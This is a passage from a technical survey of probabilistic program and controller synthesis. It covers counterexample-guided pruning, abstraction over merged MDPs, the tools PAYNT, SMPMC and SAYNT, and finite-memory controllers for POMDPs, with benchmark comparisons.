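These figures describe an early prototype. In 2021, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported a faster way of constructing counterexamples that also prunes more candidates. This, together with automatic switching between two search methods, cut the time for some hard problems from a day to minutes. One such problem was synthesizing controllers for several decision makers who each see only part of the system.

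### Why some candidates resist pruning

Conflicts are larger when the threshold is nearly achievable. In the five-state family, r₁ reaches state 2 with probability 0.947, far above the bound of 0.4, so state 0 was enough to refute r₁, and the same conflict also ruled out r₂. If the bound were 0.52, both candidates would still violate it, but the 0.5 from state 0 would be too low to show this. The subsystem would also need state 1, the conflict would include k₃, and the tool would have to check r₂ separately.

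Larger conflicts slow down the search because they rule out fewer candidates. They also take longer to find, since the prototype always looks for the smallest one. In Intrusion, at a threshold of 0.7 times the optimum, many conflicts involved only eight of the 26 holes, so each covered every permitted combination of the other 18.

Optimisation inevitably runs into this difficulty because, to prove that a design is the best, the tool has to refute designs that are almost as good, and these violate the current threshold only narrowly. This helps explain why accepting a design slightly below the optimum saves so much time.

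Whether a conflict includes a hole also depends on the hole's position. If the hole affects only one region of the Markov chain, a counterexample may lie entirely outside that region, and the conflict then doesn't include the hole. A hole that affects states throughout the chain is part of almost every counterexample.

In an extreme case, the first transition contains a hole with 100 options, all of which lead to certain failure. The choice makes no difference, but the tool checks one candidate at a time and has no information about the other options, so it includes the hole in every conflict and never prunes it. Removing this weakness requires bounds on many candidates at once, which the next section covers.

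Grid combines several of these problems. Its six holes are in only three commands, so a conflict can omit a hole only if the counterexample omits a whole command, which few can do. The tool needed more than 400 checks for 1,800 candidates, so each check removed fewer than five on average. Most of the pruning came from candidates that might never reach the target. These violate the requirement of certain arrival whatever the step limit, so the speed-up hardly depended on the threshold.

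### Advice on writing a sketch

The first decision is how many holes to use. The journal version shows part of a power-manager sketch with two queues and a separate hole for each pair of queue lengths from 1 to 9. With four possible modes for each of the 81 holes, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁸ candidates. The version in the 2019 experiments had nine holes. Grouping queue lengths into a few fill levels is one way to reduce the number of holes, but it excludes managers that choose modes based on finer distinctions.

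Holes should be local, so it helps to put them in separate commands that each apply to few states. In the first sketch, X and Y share a command, which is why the conflict included both. The designer could instead let the coin flip lead to two intermediate states, one of which then moves to X and the other to Y. The counterexample for Y = 3 would no longer contain X, and its clause would remove four candidates instead of two. This adds two states to the model and an extra step to each run, which matters if a requirement limits the number of steps.

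A hole that selects between variants can also be useful. Suppose the first hole selects one of several protocols, and each protocol has its own hole. Once a candidate fixes the first hole, the other protocols' holes are irrelevant. A conflict then contains just two holes, however many protocols the sketch offers.

Constraints shrink the search with little computation, because the solver applies them before any model checking. In Intrusion, constraints that encode knowledge about the network and the attack reduce the number of candidates from 6 × 10¹¹ to 6.8 million. Constraints can also exclude combinations that the tool can't process, such as programs with infinitely many states. But a wrong constraint may remove the only correct design, and the tool can't detect this.

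Stating several requirements usually speeds up the search. Some candidates lose too many requests and others use too much energy, and each may have a small conflict for the requirement it violates. In *Model Repair Revamped*, Češka, Dehnert and colleagues (2019) tried three requirements on a power manager with over 300,000 designs. Each requirement was achievable on its own, but no design met all three. Their method proved this within 20 minutes, whereas checking the designs one by one took more than 20 hours.

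Additional requirements also prevent useless solutions. If a robot only has to avoid collisions and the sketch allows it to wait, a robot that never moves is a correct design. Requiring a minimum probability of reaching the destination rules this out.

### How a bad sketch shows

If the loop stops after one check and reports that no design exists, the problem is probably in the fixed part of the program. This happens when a counterexample contains no holes, because the conflict is then empty and its clause excludes every candidate. Either the threshold is unrealistic or the model of the surroundings contains an error.

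If nearly every conflict in a long run includes nearly every hole, each check removes little more than one candidate. The holes may affect too much of the model, or the threshold may be close to the optimum. Testing a stricter threshold helps show which is the cause. If conflicts become much smaller, the original threshold was the main problem. If they stay large, as in Grid, the structure of the sketch is the more likely cause.

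A sketch can also contain candidates that are not valid programs. Češka and colleagues describe three common defects in their journal version:

- A variable leaves its range. If Z in the first sketch had a third option, 3, the program could move from state 1 to state 4, which does not exist.
- Two guards are true in the same state.
- No guard is true in some reachable state, so the program is stuck.

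Model checkers often assume that such defects are absent, because looking for them takes time. This may be reasonable for a single program, but a sketch with millions of candidates is likely to include some defective ones. Rejecting the whole sketch would force the designer to write complicated constraints, and rejecting defective candidates one by one would be slow. The tool instead marks the defective states and requires the program to reach them with probability zero. A defective candidate then yields a conflict like any other violation, and one check can remove many candidates with the same defect.

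Stuck states are an example of why this treatment is necessary. For a finished program, model checkers usually add a loop that keeps the program in a stuck state forever. In a sketch with holes in its guards, another candidate may have a command that leads out of that state, so treating the state as inescapable could remove a correct design, just as using state 0 alone would have removed r₂.

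## Bounding many designs at once and combining the two searches

A conflict comes from a single failed design, so it contains no information about options the design doesn't use. In the previous section's extreme case, the conflict search therefore had to try all 100 options of a hole that always leads to failure. *Shepherding Hordes of Markov Chains* (Češka, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) instead computes bounds that hold for a whole set of designs and divides the set only if the bounds are inconclusive.

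### One model for a whole set of designs

A single MDP can represent a set of Markov chains by treating the open choices as actions. The simplest such MDP has a new initial state with one action per design, and each action leads to a separate copy of that design's chain. Model-checking this MDP finds the best and worst designs exactly, but the model is as large as all the chains together. For the power manager with one queue, 16,200 chains of about 230 states each make roughly 3.7 million states.

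Češka and colleagues merge the copies. Their MDP contains each state once and doesn't record which design the system is in. Whenever the system reaches a state whose behaviour depends on a hole, the policy picks an option for that hole. A state that depends on one hole with three options has three actions, however many designs there are. The merged model has 1,752 states in the 2025 version of the power manager by Andriushchenko and colleagues.

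A policy of this MDP is consistent if it gives each hole the same option everywhere. Every design corresponds to a consistent policy, but the MDP also has inconsistent ones, which fill a hole one way in one state and another way elsewhere. Since the designs are only some of the policies,

lowest value of any policy ≤ lowest value of any design ≤ highest value of any design ≤ highest value of any policy.

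Ordinary MDP model checking computes the two outer values efficiently. In the example with 100 useless options, the lowest failure probability of any policy is 1, so one computation rejects all 100.

### Accepting, rejecting and splitting

Let L and U be the lowest and highest failure probabilities in the merged MDP, and let the requirement be "at most λ". The search then proceeds as follows:

1. If U ≤ λ, every design in the set meets the requirement.
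2. If L > λ, every design violates it, and the tool discards the set.
3. Otherwise, the tool examines the policy that achieves L. If it is consistent, it is a correct design, and a search for any one correct design can stop.
4. If it is inconsistent, the tool picks a hole for which the policy uses several options. It divides the hole's options into two groups that separate them, and repeats the procedure for each half of the set.

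Suppose a system moves to state u or state v with probability 0.5 each, and one hole with the options A and B controls both states. In u, A fails with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.5. In v, these probabilities are swapped. Both designs therefore fail with probability 0.3. The merged MDP can use A in u and B in v, so L is 0.1, and the opposite policy gives U = 0.5. For the requirement "at most 0.2", these bounds are inconclusive, and the policy that gives L is inconsistent. Splitting the hole's options leaves one design in each half, so both bounds become 0.3 and the tool rejects both halves.

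The procedure is a form of CEGAR in which the coarse abstraction produces false solutions rather than false alarms. A false solution is a policy that looks good enough but that no design can reproduce.

The search always ends, because the two bounds coincide for a set with a single design. In the worst case, it splits the sets until each holds one design and analyses almost twice as many MDPs as there are designs, and each MDP may be larger than any single design's chain. Češka and colleagues nevertheless measured speed-ups of up to 1,000 times over checking designs one by one and over the MDP with separate copies. They also found that the threshold strongly affected the running time. The same procedure can sort all designs into correct and incorrect ones or, with a threshold that tightens as in the conflict loop, find the best one.

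### Four designs, searched in two ways

An example from Andriushchenko and colleagues' 2021 paper shows how the two searches differ. From the initial state s₀, the system moves to s₁ or s₂, depending on hole X. From s₁, it fails with probability 0.6, ends safely with probability 0.2, and otherwise goes wherever hole Y leads, which is either failure or the safe end. From s₂, it fails with probability 0.2, ends safely with probability 0.6, and otherwise follows Y. The failure probability may be at most 0.3, so only design D is correct:

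| Design | X | Y | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | s₁ | failure | 0.8 |
| B | s₁ | safe end | 0.6 |
| C | s₂ | failure | 0.4 |
| D | s₂ | safe end | 0.2 |

If the conflict search starts with A, the critical subsystem must contain s₁, because every failing run passes through s₁. The transitions of s₁ involve Y, so the conflict contains both holes and removes only A. The same happens with B and C, so if the solver proposes D last, the search checks all four designs.

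The merged MDP has bounds of 0.2 and 0.8. The policy that achieves 0.2 chooses s₂ and the safe end, which is design D, so abstraction finds the correct design without any split. To classify all four designs, the tool has to split on X. One half has bounds of 0.6 and 0.8, so the tool rejects it. The other has bounds of 0.2 and 0.4, so the tool has to split it again on Y. In total, it analyses five MDPs.

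Model checking also returns bounds for each state, and these can improve the conflicts. Any design that reaches s₁ fails from there with probability at least 0.6, whatever Y is. Since A moves to s₁ with certainty, s₀ alone is enough to refute it. The conflict is now just X = s₁, which also removes B.

### Building small conflicts greedily

Instead of looking for the smallest set of program commands, as the 2019 conflict loop did, Andriushchenko and colleagues build a conflict hole by hole. For a design that violates "at most λ", the algorithm is:

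1. Start with an empty conflict.
2. Keep every state that the design can reach by passing only through states whose holes are all in the conflict. States without holes cost nothing to keep.
3. At each state on the edge of this region, replace the outgoing transitions with a shortcut. It leads to failure with the state's lower bound and to a harmless sink otherwise.
4. Model-check the result. If the failure probability exceeds λ, return the conflict.
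5. Otherwise, choose the edge state that would add the fewest new holes, add them to the conflict, and go back to step 2.

For design A, the first model consists only of a shortcut from s₀ with probability 0.2, which is too low. Adding X includes s₀'s real transition to s₁, whose shortcut has probability 0.6, and the algorithm stops. For design C, adding X gives only 0.2, the bound for s₂. The algorithm then adds Y and reaches 0.4, so this conflict still removes only one design.

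Building a conflict greedily takes at most about one model check per hole, whereas searching for the smallest command set may take exponentially many. In a maze benchmark with 20 holes and a threshold close to the achievable value, the greedy method took 0.012 seconds per conflict on average, compared with 2.6 seconds for the slower search. Without bounds, the greedy conflicts contained 63% of the holes, and with bounds they contained 46%. The slower method reduced this to 24%, but the greedy method can build many larger conflicts in the time the slower one takes to find a single small one. The bounds helped much more on a pole-balancing benchmark, where they reduced the share of holes in a conflict from 87% to 16%.

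For a lower-bound requirement, the shortcuts lead to the goal and use upper bounds. This avoids the error from the previous section, where a conflict from r₁ removed the correct design r₂. Some design in that family reaches the goal with certainty from each of states 1 and 2, so both shortcuts have probability 1. State 0 alone therefore can't refute r₁, and the algorithm has to add k₃.

For an "at most" requirement, the definition in the 2025 article by Andriushchenko and colleagues uses upper bounds instead of lower bounds, presumably by mistake. In the four-design example, the upper bound for s₀ is 0.8, so a tool that followed the printed definition would reject all four designs, including D, with an empty conflict.

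### Sharing time between the searches

Bounds for millions of designs at once may be too loose to shrink any conflict. Splitting the set tightens the bounds, but each subset then needs its own MDP analysis, which usually takes much longer than checking one design. The combined algorithm therefore alternates between the two searches. Abstraction takes one set of designs and either decides it or splits it. The conflict search then uses the new bounds to remove individual designs, along with all others that share their conflicts, until its time runs out.

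The time limit depends on how many designs each search has removed per second. In the 2021 version, the conflict search gets the time that abstraction has just used, multiplied by the ratio of the two rates. If conflicts remove designs twice as fast, they get twice the time in the next round. The 2025 version balances the totals instead:

next time slot = T_A · (r_C / r_A) − T_C,

where T_A and T_C are the total times used so far by abstraction and the conflict search, and r_A and r_C are their rates. If abstraction has used 10 seconds and removes 100 designs per second, while the conflict search has used 12 seconds and removes 300, the next slot is 10 · 3 − 12 = 18 seconds. The conflict search has then had three times as much time as abstraction, in line with its rate.

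PAYNT implements these methods on top of the model checker Storm. It accepts sketches in PRISM's language and offers abstraction, conflict-based search and their combination as separate engines. A stack holds the sets of designs that abstraction has yet to examine, and an SMT formula describes the designs that neither search has ruled out.

### The 2021 results

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the combination with abstraction and with the 2019 conflict loop, on one thread of a laptop processor and with a limit of two hours. These are the times for the harder of two thresholds:

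| Model | Designs | Merged MDP / average chain (states) | Conflicts (2019) | Abstraction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 1.3 million | 6,600 / 5,600 | timeout | 23 s | 6 s |
| Maze | 1 million | 9,000 / 5,400 | 6,069 s | 26 s | 9 s |
| Power manager, two queues | 43 million | 9,500 / 2,200 | 2,782 s | 81 s | 76 s |
| Grid | 65,000 | 11,500 / 1,200 | 93 s | 540 s | 33 s |
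| Herman's protocol, small | about 500 | 48,000 / 5,200 | timeout | 269 s | 29 s |

Abstraction did well where the merged MDP was not much larger than a single chain, and poorly on Grid and Herman's protocol, where the merged MDP was about nine times as large. This size ratio predicted performance much better than the number of designs did. On the small version of Herman's protocol, abstraction needed more rounds (643) than there were designs (about 500).

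The largest gain came on a version of Herman's protocol with 3.1 million designs. The task was to keep the expected number of rounds until the ring stabilises below a bound, which Andriushchenko and colleagues set just under the best achievable value. Abstraction alone took 47 hours to prove that no design meets this bound, longer than checking the designs one by one, which took more than 27 hours. The combined method took 13.4 minutes. It used two rounds of abstraction, then covered the remaining designs with 14,280 conflict checks, averaging over 200 designs per check. Finding the best design took 55 hours with abstraction alone and 16.8 minutes with the combined method. Accepting a design within 5% of the best reduced the combined method's time to 5.1 minutes.

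Most of these tests used thresholds that no design could meet, so every method had to rule out the entire set. This reduces the role of luck. When correct designs exist, a search can stop at the first one it finds, and its running time depends heavily on the order in which it visits the designs. The results therefore show how quickly a method can prove that no design meets a threshold, or that a design is the best, but not how quickly it finds a good one.

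Heck and colleagues later found that running times can differ greatly. They tested PAYNT on a version of Herman's protocol. When no design met the requirement, the combined engine needed 59 seconds and abstraction needed 83. When some designs met it, the combined engine took 1,214 seconds to find one, while abstraction and the conflict engine took 36 seconds each.

### Coloured MDPs and a better choice of split

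In February 2025, Andriushchenko and colleagues generalised the method using coloured MDPs. A coloured MDP is a merged MDP in which each action has a colour, a label listing the hole options it requires. For every complete design, each state must have exactly one action whose colour matches the design.

Their example is a counter x that starts at 3 and stays between 2 and 6. If x is at most H₁, the counter tries to go up by H₂, and otherwise it goes down by H₂. H₁ can be 3 or 4, and H₂ can be 1 or 2. In state 3, the counter tries to go up whatever H₁ is, so there are only two actions, coloured H₂ = 1 and H₂ = 2. In state 4, the direction depends on H₁, so there are four actions, one for each combination. The same format can represent a program sketch, a controller that sees only part of the state, or several controllers that act separately, so one search procedure works for all three.

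The article also introduces a new rule for choosing which hole to split. If the policy behind the lower bound is inconsistent in several holes, the tool gives each of them a score:

score(h) = Σ visits(s) · (worst(s, h) − best(s, h)), summing over all states s.

The term visits(s) is the expected number of times the policy passes through s. The terms in brackets are the highest and lowest failure probabilities that the conflicting options of h produce in s, assuming the lowest possible failure probability from the next state on. In the example with u and v, the options differ by 0.4 in each state and the policy visits each state 0.5 times on average, so the hole scores 0.4. A hole whose options differ by only 0.02 in a state with three expected visits scores 0.06. The tool splits the first hole because its inconsistency probably distorts the bound more.

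With several requirements, PAYNT uses a simpler measure to choose which hole to split. It discards a set if all its policies violate some requirement, and drops any requirement that all of them meet. For each remaining requirement, it takes a policy that satisfies that requirement. It then compares the options these policies use and splits the hole where they differ most.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the new version with a limit of 30 minutes, compared with two hours for the old one:

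| Model | Designs | Combined | Abstraction | Conflicts | Best engine of the 2021 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power manager, one queue | 16,200 | 138 s | 110 s | 757 s | 353 s |
| Grid, larger version | 65,000 | 22 s | 64 s | 22 s | 3,851 s |
| Herman's protocol | 3.1 million | 18 s | 61 s | timeout | 48 s |
| Maze | 9.4 million | under 1 s | under 1 s | timeout | 3,028 s |
| Pole balancing | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | not supported | 3 s | not supported | 5,540 s |
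| Refuelling | 1.1 × 10⁴¹ | under 1 s | 104 s | timeout | timeout |

For the maze, the new rule cut the number of abstraction rounds by a factor of about 1,000. On the refuelling problem, adding two conflict checks reduced the number of rounds from 76,000 to 61. The combination is not always the fastest. The conflict search also cannot handle the pole-balancing requirement, which maximises an expected reward.

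On the new model of Herman's protocol, the old version needed 48 seconds and the new version 18, so the improvement from the algorithm is less than a factor of three. The 13.4 minutes from 2021 are not comparable with the 18 seconds because, although the number of designs is the same, the 2021 run used an older computer and a merged model with about 6,000 states instead of 18,753.

### Model checking inside the solver

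In November 2025, Heck and colleagues presented satisfiability modulo probabilistic model checking, or SMPMC. In the 2019 loop, the SMT solver fills every hole before the model checker checks the design. The solver in SMPMC fills the holes one by one, and after each step the model checker computes bounds for the MDP that leaves the remaining holes open. If even the best policy misses the threshold, no completion can meet it, and the solver has to revise its choices.

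In Heck and colleagues' example of a beetle on coloured tiles, the solver may first send the beetle north on yellow tiles, south on red and west on blue, leaving green undecided. The model checker finds that the beetle cannot reach its target whichever direction is chosen for green. The beetle also never reaches a red tile, so SMPMC drops the choice for red from the conflict. The remaining conflict, yellow north and blue west, rules out all 16 combinations of directions for red and green. To find it, SMPMC only needs to check which states are reachable, not search for the smallest counterexample.

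SMPMC also accepts any logical constraint on the holes, such as a limit of five nodes on a policy's decision tree. It supports robust synthesis too, which means finding one policy that works in several environments. The solver proposes a policy, searches for an environment in which it fails, and uses that failure to exclude the policy and possibly others. For example, a policy that works from the beetle's usual starting cell may fail from the bottom right corner.

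Heck and colleagues tested SMPMC on 372 problems with a limit of 30 minutes each. They compared it with PAYNT and with an SMT solver that received the entire problem, including the probabilities, as one formula. The table shows how many problems each method solved:

| Type of problem | Problems | SMPMC | PAYNT, abstraction | PAYNT, conflicts | Single formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical constraints and several environments | 112 | 77 | not supported | not supported | 24 |
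| Logical constraints only | 72 | 54 | not supported | 54 | 31 |
| Several environments only | 82 | 43 | 43 | not supported | 7 |
| Neither | 106 | 88 | 86 | 24 | 30 |

SMPMC solved 262 problems, including 75 that no other method solved. However, 53 of those 75 are in the first row, where PAYNT could not compete. In the other rows, SMPMC did about as well as PAYNT's best engine, though the two often solved different problems. With several environments, for instance, each solved 16 problems that the other did not. PAYNT's conflict engine could not accept 57 of the 106 problems in the last row, so its low total there is due to missing features as well as speed.

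Each method is much faster than the other on some problems. SMPMC needed under two seconds for a maze on which abstraction timed out. But it took 159 seconds to show that no version of Herman's protocol met the requirement, almost twice as long as abstraction. It also failed on a drone problem with more than 10¹¹³ designs, which abstraction solved in a few seconds. One likely reason is that PAYNT uses the model checker's results to decide which hole to split, while SMPMC leaves this decision to the solver.

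Single timings can be misleading, because abstraction's running time varied widely between two studies on models with the same number of states and designs. It timed out on the maze in one study but solved a maze of the same size in under a second in the 2025 PAYNT evaluation. On the larger grid, it took 64 seconds in one study and over 30 minutes in the other. The requirements or settings presumably differed.

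### Choosing a search

Checking every design is the baseline, and its running time is easy to estimate. In the large version of Herman's protocol, one check took about 0.03 seconds, so a thousand designs would take about half a minute. Enumeration also gives the exact value of every design and is easy to parallelize. A more elaborate search is worth setting up only if enumeration would take too long.

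Conflicts work well if a few holes are usually enough to cause a violation and if the merged MDP would be much larger than a single chain, as in Grid. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that when this search fails, it tends to remove a large part of the designs quickly using small conflicts, then find no more small conflicts and remove the rest almost one by one. Conflicts that keep growing during a run are therefore a sign to switch to the other search.

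Abstraction works better when the merged MDP is only slightly larger than a single chain and filling a hole differently in different states brings little advantage. It also suits tasks that require sorting all designs, since it can accept a whole set at once. If the bounds hardly change after several splits, or the number of sets approaches the number of designs, abstraction takes more work than enumeration would.

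The combination is a reasonable choice for a large problem of unknown structure, especially if the goal is to prove that a design is optimal or that no correct design exists. Andriushchenko and colleagues recommend it because it doesn't require prior knowledge of the problem. However, it was slow to find a correct version of Herman's protocol, so it may be worth running plain abstraction alongside it when any correct design will do. If the design has to satisfy logical constraints and also work in several environments, SMPMC is the only one of these tools that applies.

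Evolutionary search keeps a population of designs and repeatedly varies and recombines the best ones. It doesn't cover the whole set, so it can't prove that a design is optimal or that no correct design exists. Model checking still establishes whether the design it returns meets the requirements. Evolutionary search is therefore an option when the set is too large for any exhaustive method and a good design is enough. Andriushchenko and colleagues mention such methods but don't compare their speed with PAYNT's. An exhaustive search can also use the value of a good design found by evolutionary search as its starting threshold, so it only has to look for something better.

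## Synthesising controllers with limited observation and memory

The power manager in the first section chooses its mode using only the current fill level. Memory often helps a controller because earlier observations can distinguish situations that look the same now. The search methods from the previous section can also design controllers with memory if the memory has a fixed size. Without this limit, no algorithm solves the problem in general.

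### Why unlimited memory makes the problem undecidable

In an MDP, some optimal policy for reaching a target is memoryless, so there are only finitely many policies to compare. In a POMDP, the best action can depend on the controller's entire history of observations and actions, which can be arbitrarily long.

In the extreme case, all states look alike, so observations contain no information and a policy is just a fixed sequence of actions. A tool can compute the probability that a given sequence reaches the target, but there is no general limit on how long a successful sequence may need to be. One can even build a POMDP in which the actions encode the steps of a computer program, and a sequence exceeds the threshold only if the steps are correct and the program halts. An algorithm that worked for every POMDP would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A deadline makes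 the problem decidable because only finitely many histories fit within it.

Finite memory is still enough for some requirements without a deadline. In *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) prove this for avoiding bad states forever with probability above α. Their proof uses beliefs, which are probability distributions over the states the system could be in, given the history. Let W be the set of beliefs from which some policy stays safe with certainty. A run that stays safe forever reaches W with probability 1, so a policy that is safe with probability above α reaches W within some number of steps d with probability above α. A controller can copy this policy for d steps, which takes finite memory, and then switch to a finite-memory policy that stays safe from W.

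A search through ever larger memories therefore finds a safe controller if one exists, but runs forever if none does. The threshold has to be strict because there may be no finite-state controller that attains the best value policies can approach.

### Turning a controller into holes

A finite-state controller has k memory states. If it is in memory state n and sees observation z, it takes action γ(n, z) and moves to memory state δ(n, z). Each combination of memory state and observation therefore has two holes, one for the action and one for the memory update. With a actions and m observations, there are

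(a · k)ᵏᵐ controllers.

With four actions and five observations, this gives 4⁵ = 1,024 controllers without memory, 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion) with two memory states, and about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ with three.

A controller and a POMDP together form a Markov chain whose states are pairs of a system state and a memory state. The merged MDP from the previous section has the same states, so its policies can depend on the hidden system state. Here, a policy is consistent if it makes the same choice in all pairs with the same observation and memory state.

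All these controllers are deterministic. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* that finding the best one of a fixed size is NP-complete. A randomised controller chooses its actions with probabilities that can take any value from 0 to 1. Finding the best randomised controller is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

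### Adding memory where it is missing

The 2022 method starts with memoryless controllers and adds memory only where it seems to help. An inner loop uses the bounds and conflicts from the previous section to search the current set of controllers. An outer loop then uses the results to select which observation should get another memory state.

One example is a slippery maze with 11 cells, where each move succeeds with probability 0.9. The agent starts in a random cell and should reach the target in as few steps as possible, but some cells look the same. In one pair of identical-looking cells, it should go right in the first and left in the second. No memoryless controller can do both, so the inner loop finds none that is certain to reach the target. The best policy of the merged MDP does both, and this inconsistency gets the highest score, so the tool adds a memory state for that observation.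 The next round fails because another observation requires both up and down moves, and the tool adds memory there too. In the third round, the tool finds a controller that takes about 7.17 steps on average, and adding more memory cannot improve this.

Adding memory for only one observation keeps the search small. With four actions and five observations, a second memory state for one observation gives at most 8⁶ = 262,144 controllers, compared with 1.07 billion if every observation has two memory states.

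If the inner loop has found a controller, the outer loop compares it with the best policy of the merged MDP. For each observation where the two choose different actions, it estimates the possible gain with a score like the one used in the previous section to split holes. The estimate can be too optimistic because the policy may rely on information that the controller never receives.

Extra memory also creates duplicate controllers, because swapping the names of two memory states doesn't change what a controller does. The tool removes duplicates by restricting the actions. In the maze, it forbids "left" in the first memory state and "right" in the second. This is safe the first time, but repeated restrictions can exclude the best controller, as happened on three benchmarks. Without the restrictions, the tool kept adding memory to the same observation in one maze and never found the optimum.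 Memory that accumulates at one observation while the value stays the same is a sign of this problem.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the method on one processor core, mainly against belief-based methods in PRISM and Storm. On a drone model, it found a controller that succeeds with probability 0.97 after 611 seconds, while Storm reached 0.92 after 1,902 seconds. On a rock-collecting task, where lower values are better, Storm reached 20 and the new method 42. In a hallway model, the new method needed 14.9 steps on average and Storm 19.2, but in experiments published a year later, Storm reached 12.55 on a hallway model of the same size.

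### Exchanging results with a belief-based search

Belief-based methods don't fix the memory in advance. Suppose a robot is in one of two identical-looking rooms, each with probability 1/2. In one room the exit is blocked, and in the other each attempt to open it succeeds with probability 1/2. After one failed attempt, the probability that the robot is in the blocked room rises to

(1/2 · 1) / (1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2) = 2/3,

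and after further failures to 4/5, 8/9 and so on.

If each belief becomes a state, the POMDP turns into an MDP, and a policy can choose the best action from the current belief alone. But the robot's belief never repeats as long as its attempts fail, so this belief MDP has infinitely many states. Storm explores only part of it and computes values as if the robot switches to a simple backup controller at the edge of that part. If the backup succeeds from state s with probability p(s), a belief b at the edge gets the value Σ b(s) · p(s). A real controller can make the same switch, so it can achieve the computed value.

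*Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) gives two small examples that show why neither searching over controllers nor exploring beliefs is enough on its own. In the first, the best controller repeats one action and needs four steps on average. A search over controllers finds it in under a second. Storm explores 1,000 beliefs and still gets about 4.1 steps, because its backup controller chooses actions at random. The second example has only nine beliefs, so exploration is easy, but the best controller needs three memory states, and the search has to cover about 20 billion candidates.

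Their tool, SAYNT, alternates between the two methods, by default with 60 seconds of controller search and 10 seconds of belief exploration. The exploration uses the best controller from the search as its backup. The search first tries controllers restricted to the actions that the exploration's policy used for each observation, and it uses the number of different actions to estimate how much memory each observation needs. In the second example, this reduced the model checks needed to find the optimum from 105 to 23.

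SAYNT returns two controllers, a large one based on beliefs and a small one from the search. Each cell in the table shows a controller's value, its size and the time taken to find it, with a limit of 15 minutes. Size is the number of entries needed to store the actions and memory updates.

| Model and aim | PAYNT | Storm | SAYNT, belief-based | SAYNT, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes+, few steps | 8,223 (42; 118 s) | 18,870 (8,100; 376 s) | 4,805 (8,100; 173 s) | 6,591 (34; 114 s) |
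| Refuel-20, high probability | 0.02 (348; 922 s) | 0.15 (1,200; 468 s) | 0.24 (1,500; 386 s) | 0.20 (360; 173 s) |
| Network 3-8-20, low cost | 11.04 (4,400; 638 s) | 10.27 (64,000; 238 s) | 10.00 (38,000; 742 s) | 11.04 (4,800; 379 s) |
| Hallway, few steps | 15.54 (66; 26 s) | 12.55 (1,900; 916 s) | 12.55 (1,800; 263 s) | 15.46 (86; 293 s) |
| Tiger-95, high reward | 7.93 (34; 547 s) | 50.38 (58; under 1 s) | 50.38 (58; 71 s) | 31.61 (48; 513 s) |

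Andriushchenko and colleagues designed Lanes+ so that both older methods would perform poorly on it, and they left out models that PAYNT or Storm solved within seconds. The gains are therefore larger than a user should expect on an average problem. SAYNT used a third to a quarter as much computer memory as Storm, which quickly reached the 64 GB limit.

A controller's value, even a good one, doesn't show how much the controller could be improved. For Lanes+, a separate calculation proved that no policy needs fewer than 4,805 steps, so SAYNT's controller is optimal. For Refuel-20, SAYNT achieved 0.24 and the upper bound is 0.99, so the optimum could be anywhere in between.

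The form of the controller can also limit the result. By default, the search considers controllers that update their memory before they see the next observation. In one small example, the best such controller with two memory states takes 14 steps on average, whereas one that waits for the next observation takes 12. But with four actions, five observations and two memory states, waiting increases the number of possible controllers from 1.07 billion to about 10²¹. On two benchmarks, this larger search improved the values by 2% and 4%.

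### Other methods and their guarantees

SARSOP, an established solver, computes values for a selection of beliefs. It is mainly for discounted rewards, which lose a fixed percentage of their value with each step, so the distant future hardly matters. In a preliminary comparison in the 2023 paper, SARSOP beat SAYNT on most benchmarks with common discount factors, but it usually produced poor controllers when there was almost no discounting and there were many beliefs. Its policies also must keep calculating the belief while the system runs. For requirements without discounting, the belief-based methods in PRISM and Storm can provide an achievable value and a bound that no policy can beat.

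Controllers can also be randomised. In the maze, a controller that flips a coin in the ambiguous cells will eventually reach the target without any memory, though it may take many steps. Parameter synthesis can search for suitable action probabilities, and a model checker can then verify the resulting controller exactly. The search is a difficult optimisation problem with up to thousands of variables, so it often can't guarantee that the result is close to the global optimum. Random behaviour is also harder to test and explain.

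Gradient methods improve a randomised controller in small steps, as *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) describes. The method uses the Markov chain's equations to calculate how the value would change if the controller chose an action, or a memory update, slightly more often. It then adjusts all these probabilities in the direction that improves the value, and repeats. On a single POMDP, it converges to a local optimum, so a controller that behaves quite differently might still achieve a better value.

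Game-based abstraction gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal in a POMDP. Winterer, Junges and colleagues (2017), in *Strategy Synthesis in POMDPs via Game-Based Abstractions*, apply it to a robot that knows its own position but sees moving obstacles only when they are close. They merge all states that look the same to the robot. The robot chooses an action, and an opponent then chooses which of the merged states the system is in. The opponent can place unseen obstacles where they do most harm, which makes them more dangerous than they really are. If the robot reaches its goal with probability 0.9 in the game, it therefore does at least as well in the original POMDP.

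The method can fail to find a good policy even if one exists. Winterer and colleagues make the game more accurate by adding the last observed position of each obstacle to the state, which leaves the opponent fewer options. They can also change the task by placing cameras in the environment. They report speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude over an earlier POMDP verification method, but only for planning problems of this type.

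CEGAR for POMDPs can start by assuming that the controller sees everything, then exclude policies that depend on hidden information. The merged MDP works similarly. Winterer and colleagues mention a counterexample-based abstraction-refinement framework for POMDPs, but in 2017 it had no available implementation and nobody had analysed how well it scaled.

### One controller for a set of models

A controller that is optimal for one model may fail if the model is slightly wrong. A hidden-model POMDP is a set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations. One of these POMDPs is the real system, but which one is unknown. A controller's robust value is its worst value across the set.

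Galesloot and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a small grid with an obstacle in one of three places. An optimal controller for one obstacle position hits the obstacle in at least one of the others. Their method finds a controller with two memory states that works for all three, with a collision probability of at most about 2%. It uses the following loop:

1. Find the model in which the current controller performs worst.
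2. Take ten gradient steps that improve the controller on this model.
3. Return to step 1, and keep the controller with the best robust value so far.

The worst model is the counterexample. PAYNT finds it by reversing the roles from the previous section, so that the controller is fixed and the models form the set of designs.

Improving the controller on one model can make it worse on another, so the robust value may fall between rounds. The loop is also not guaranteed to find the best robust controller. But PAYNT covers the whole set in each round, so the reported value is guaranteed for every model in the set, though not for systems outside it.

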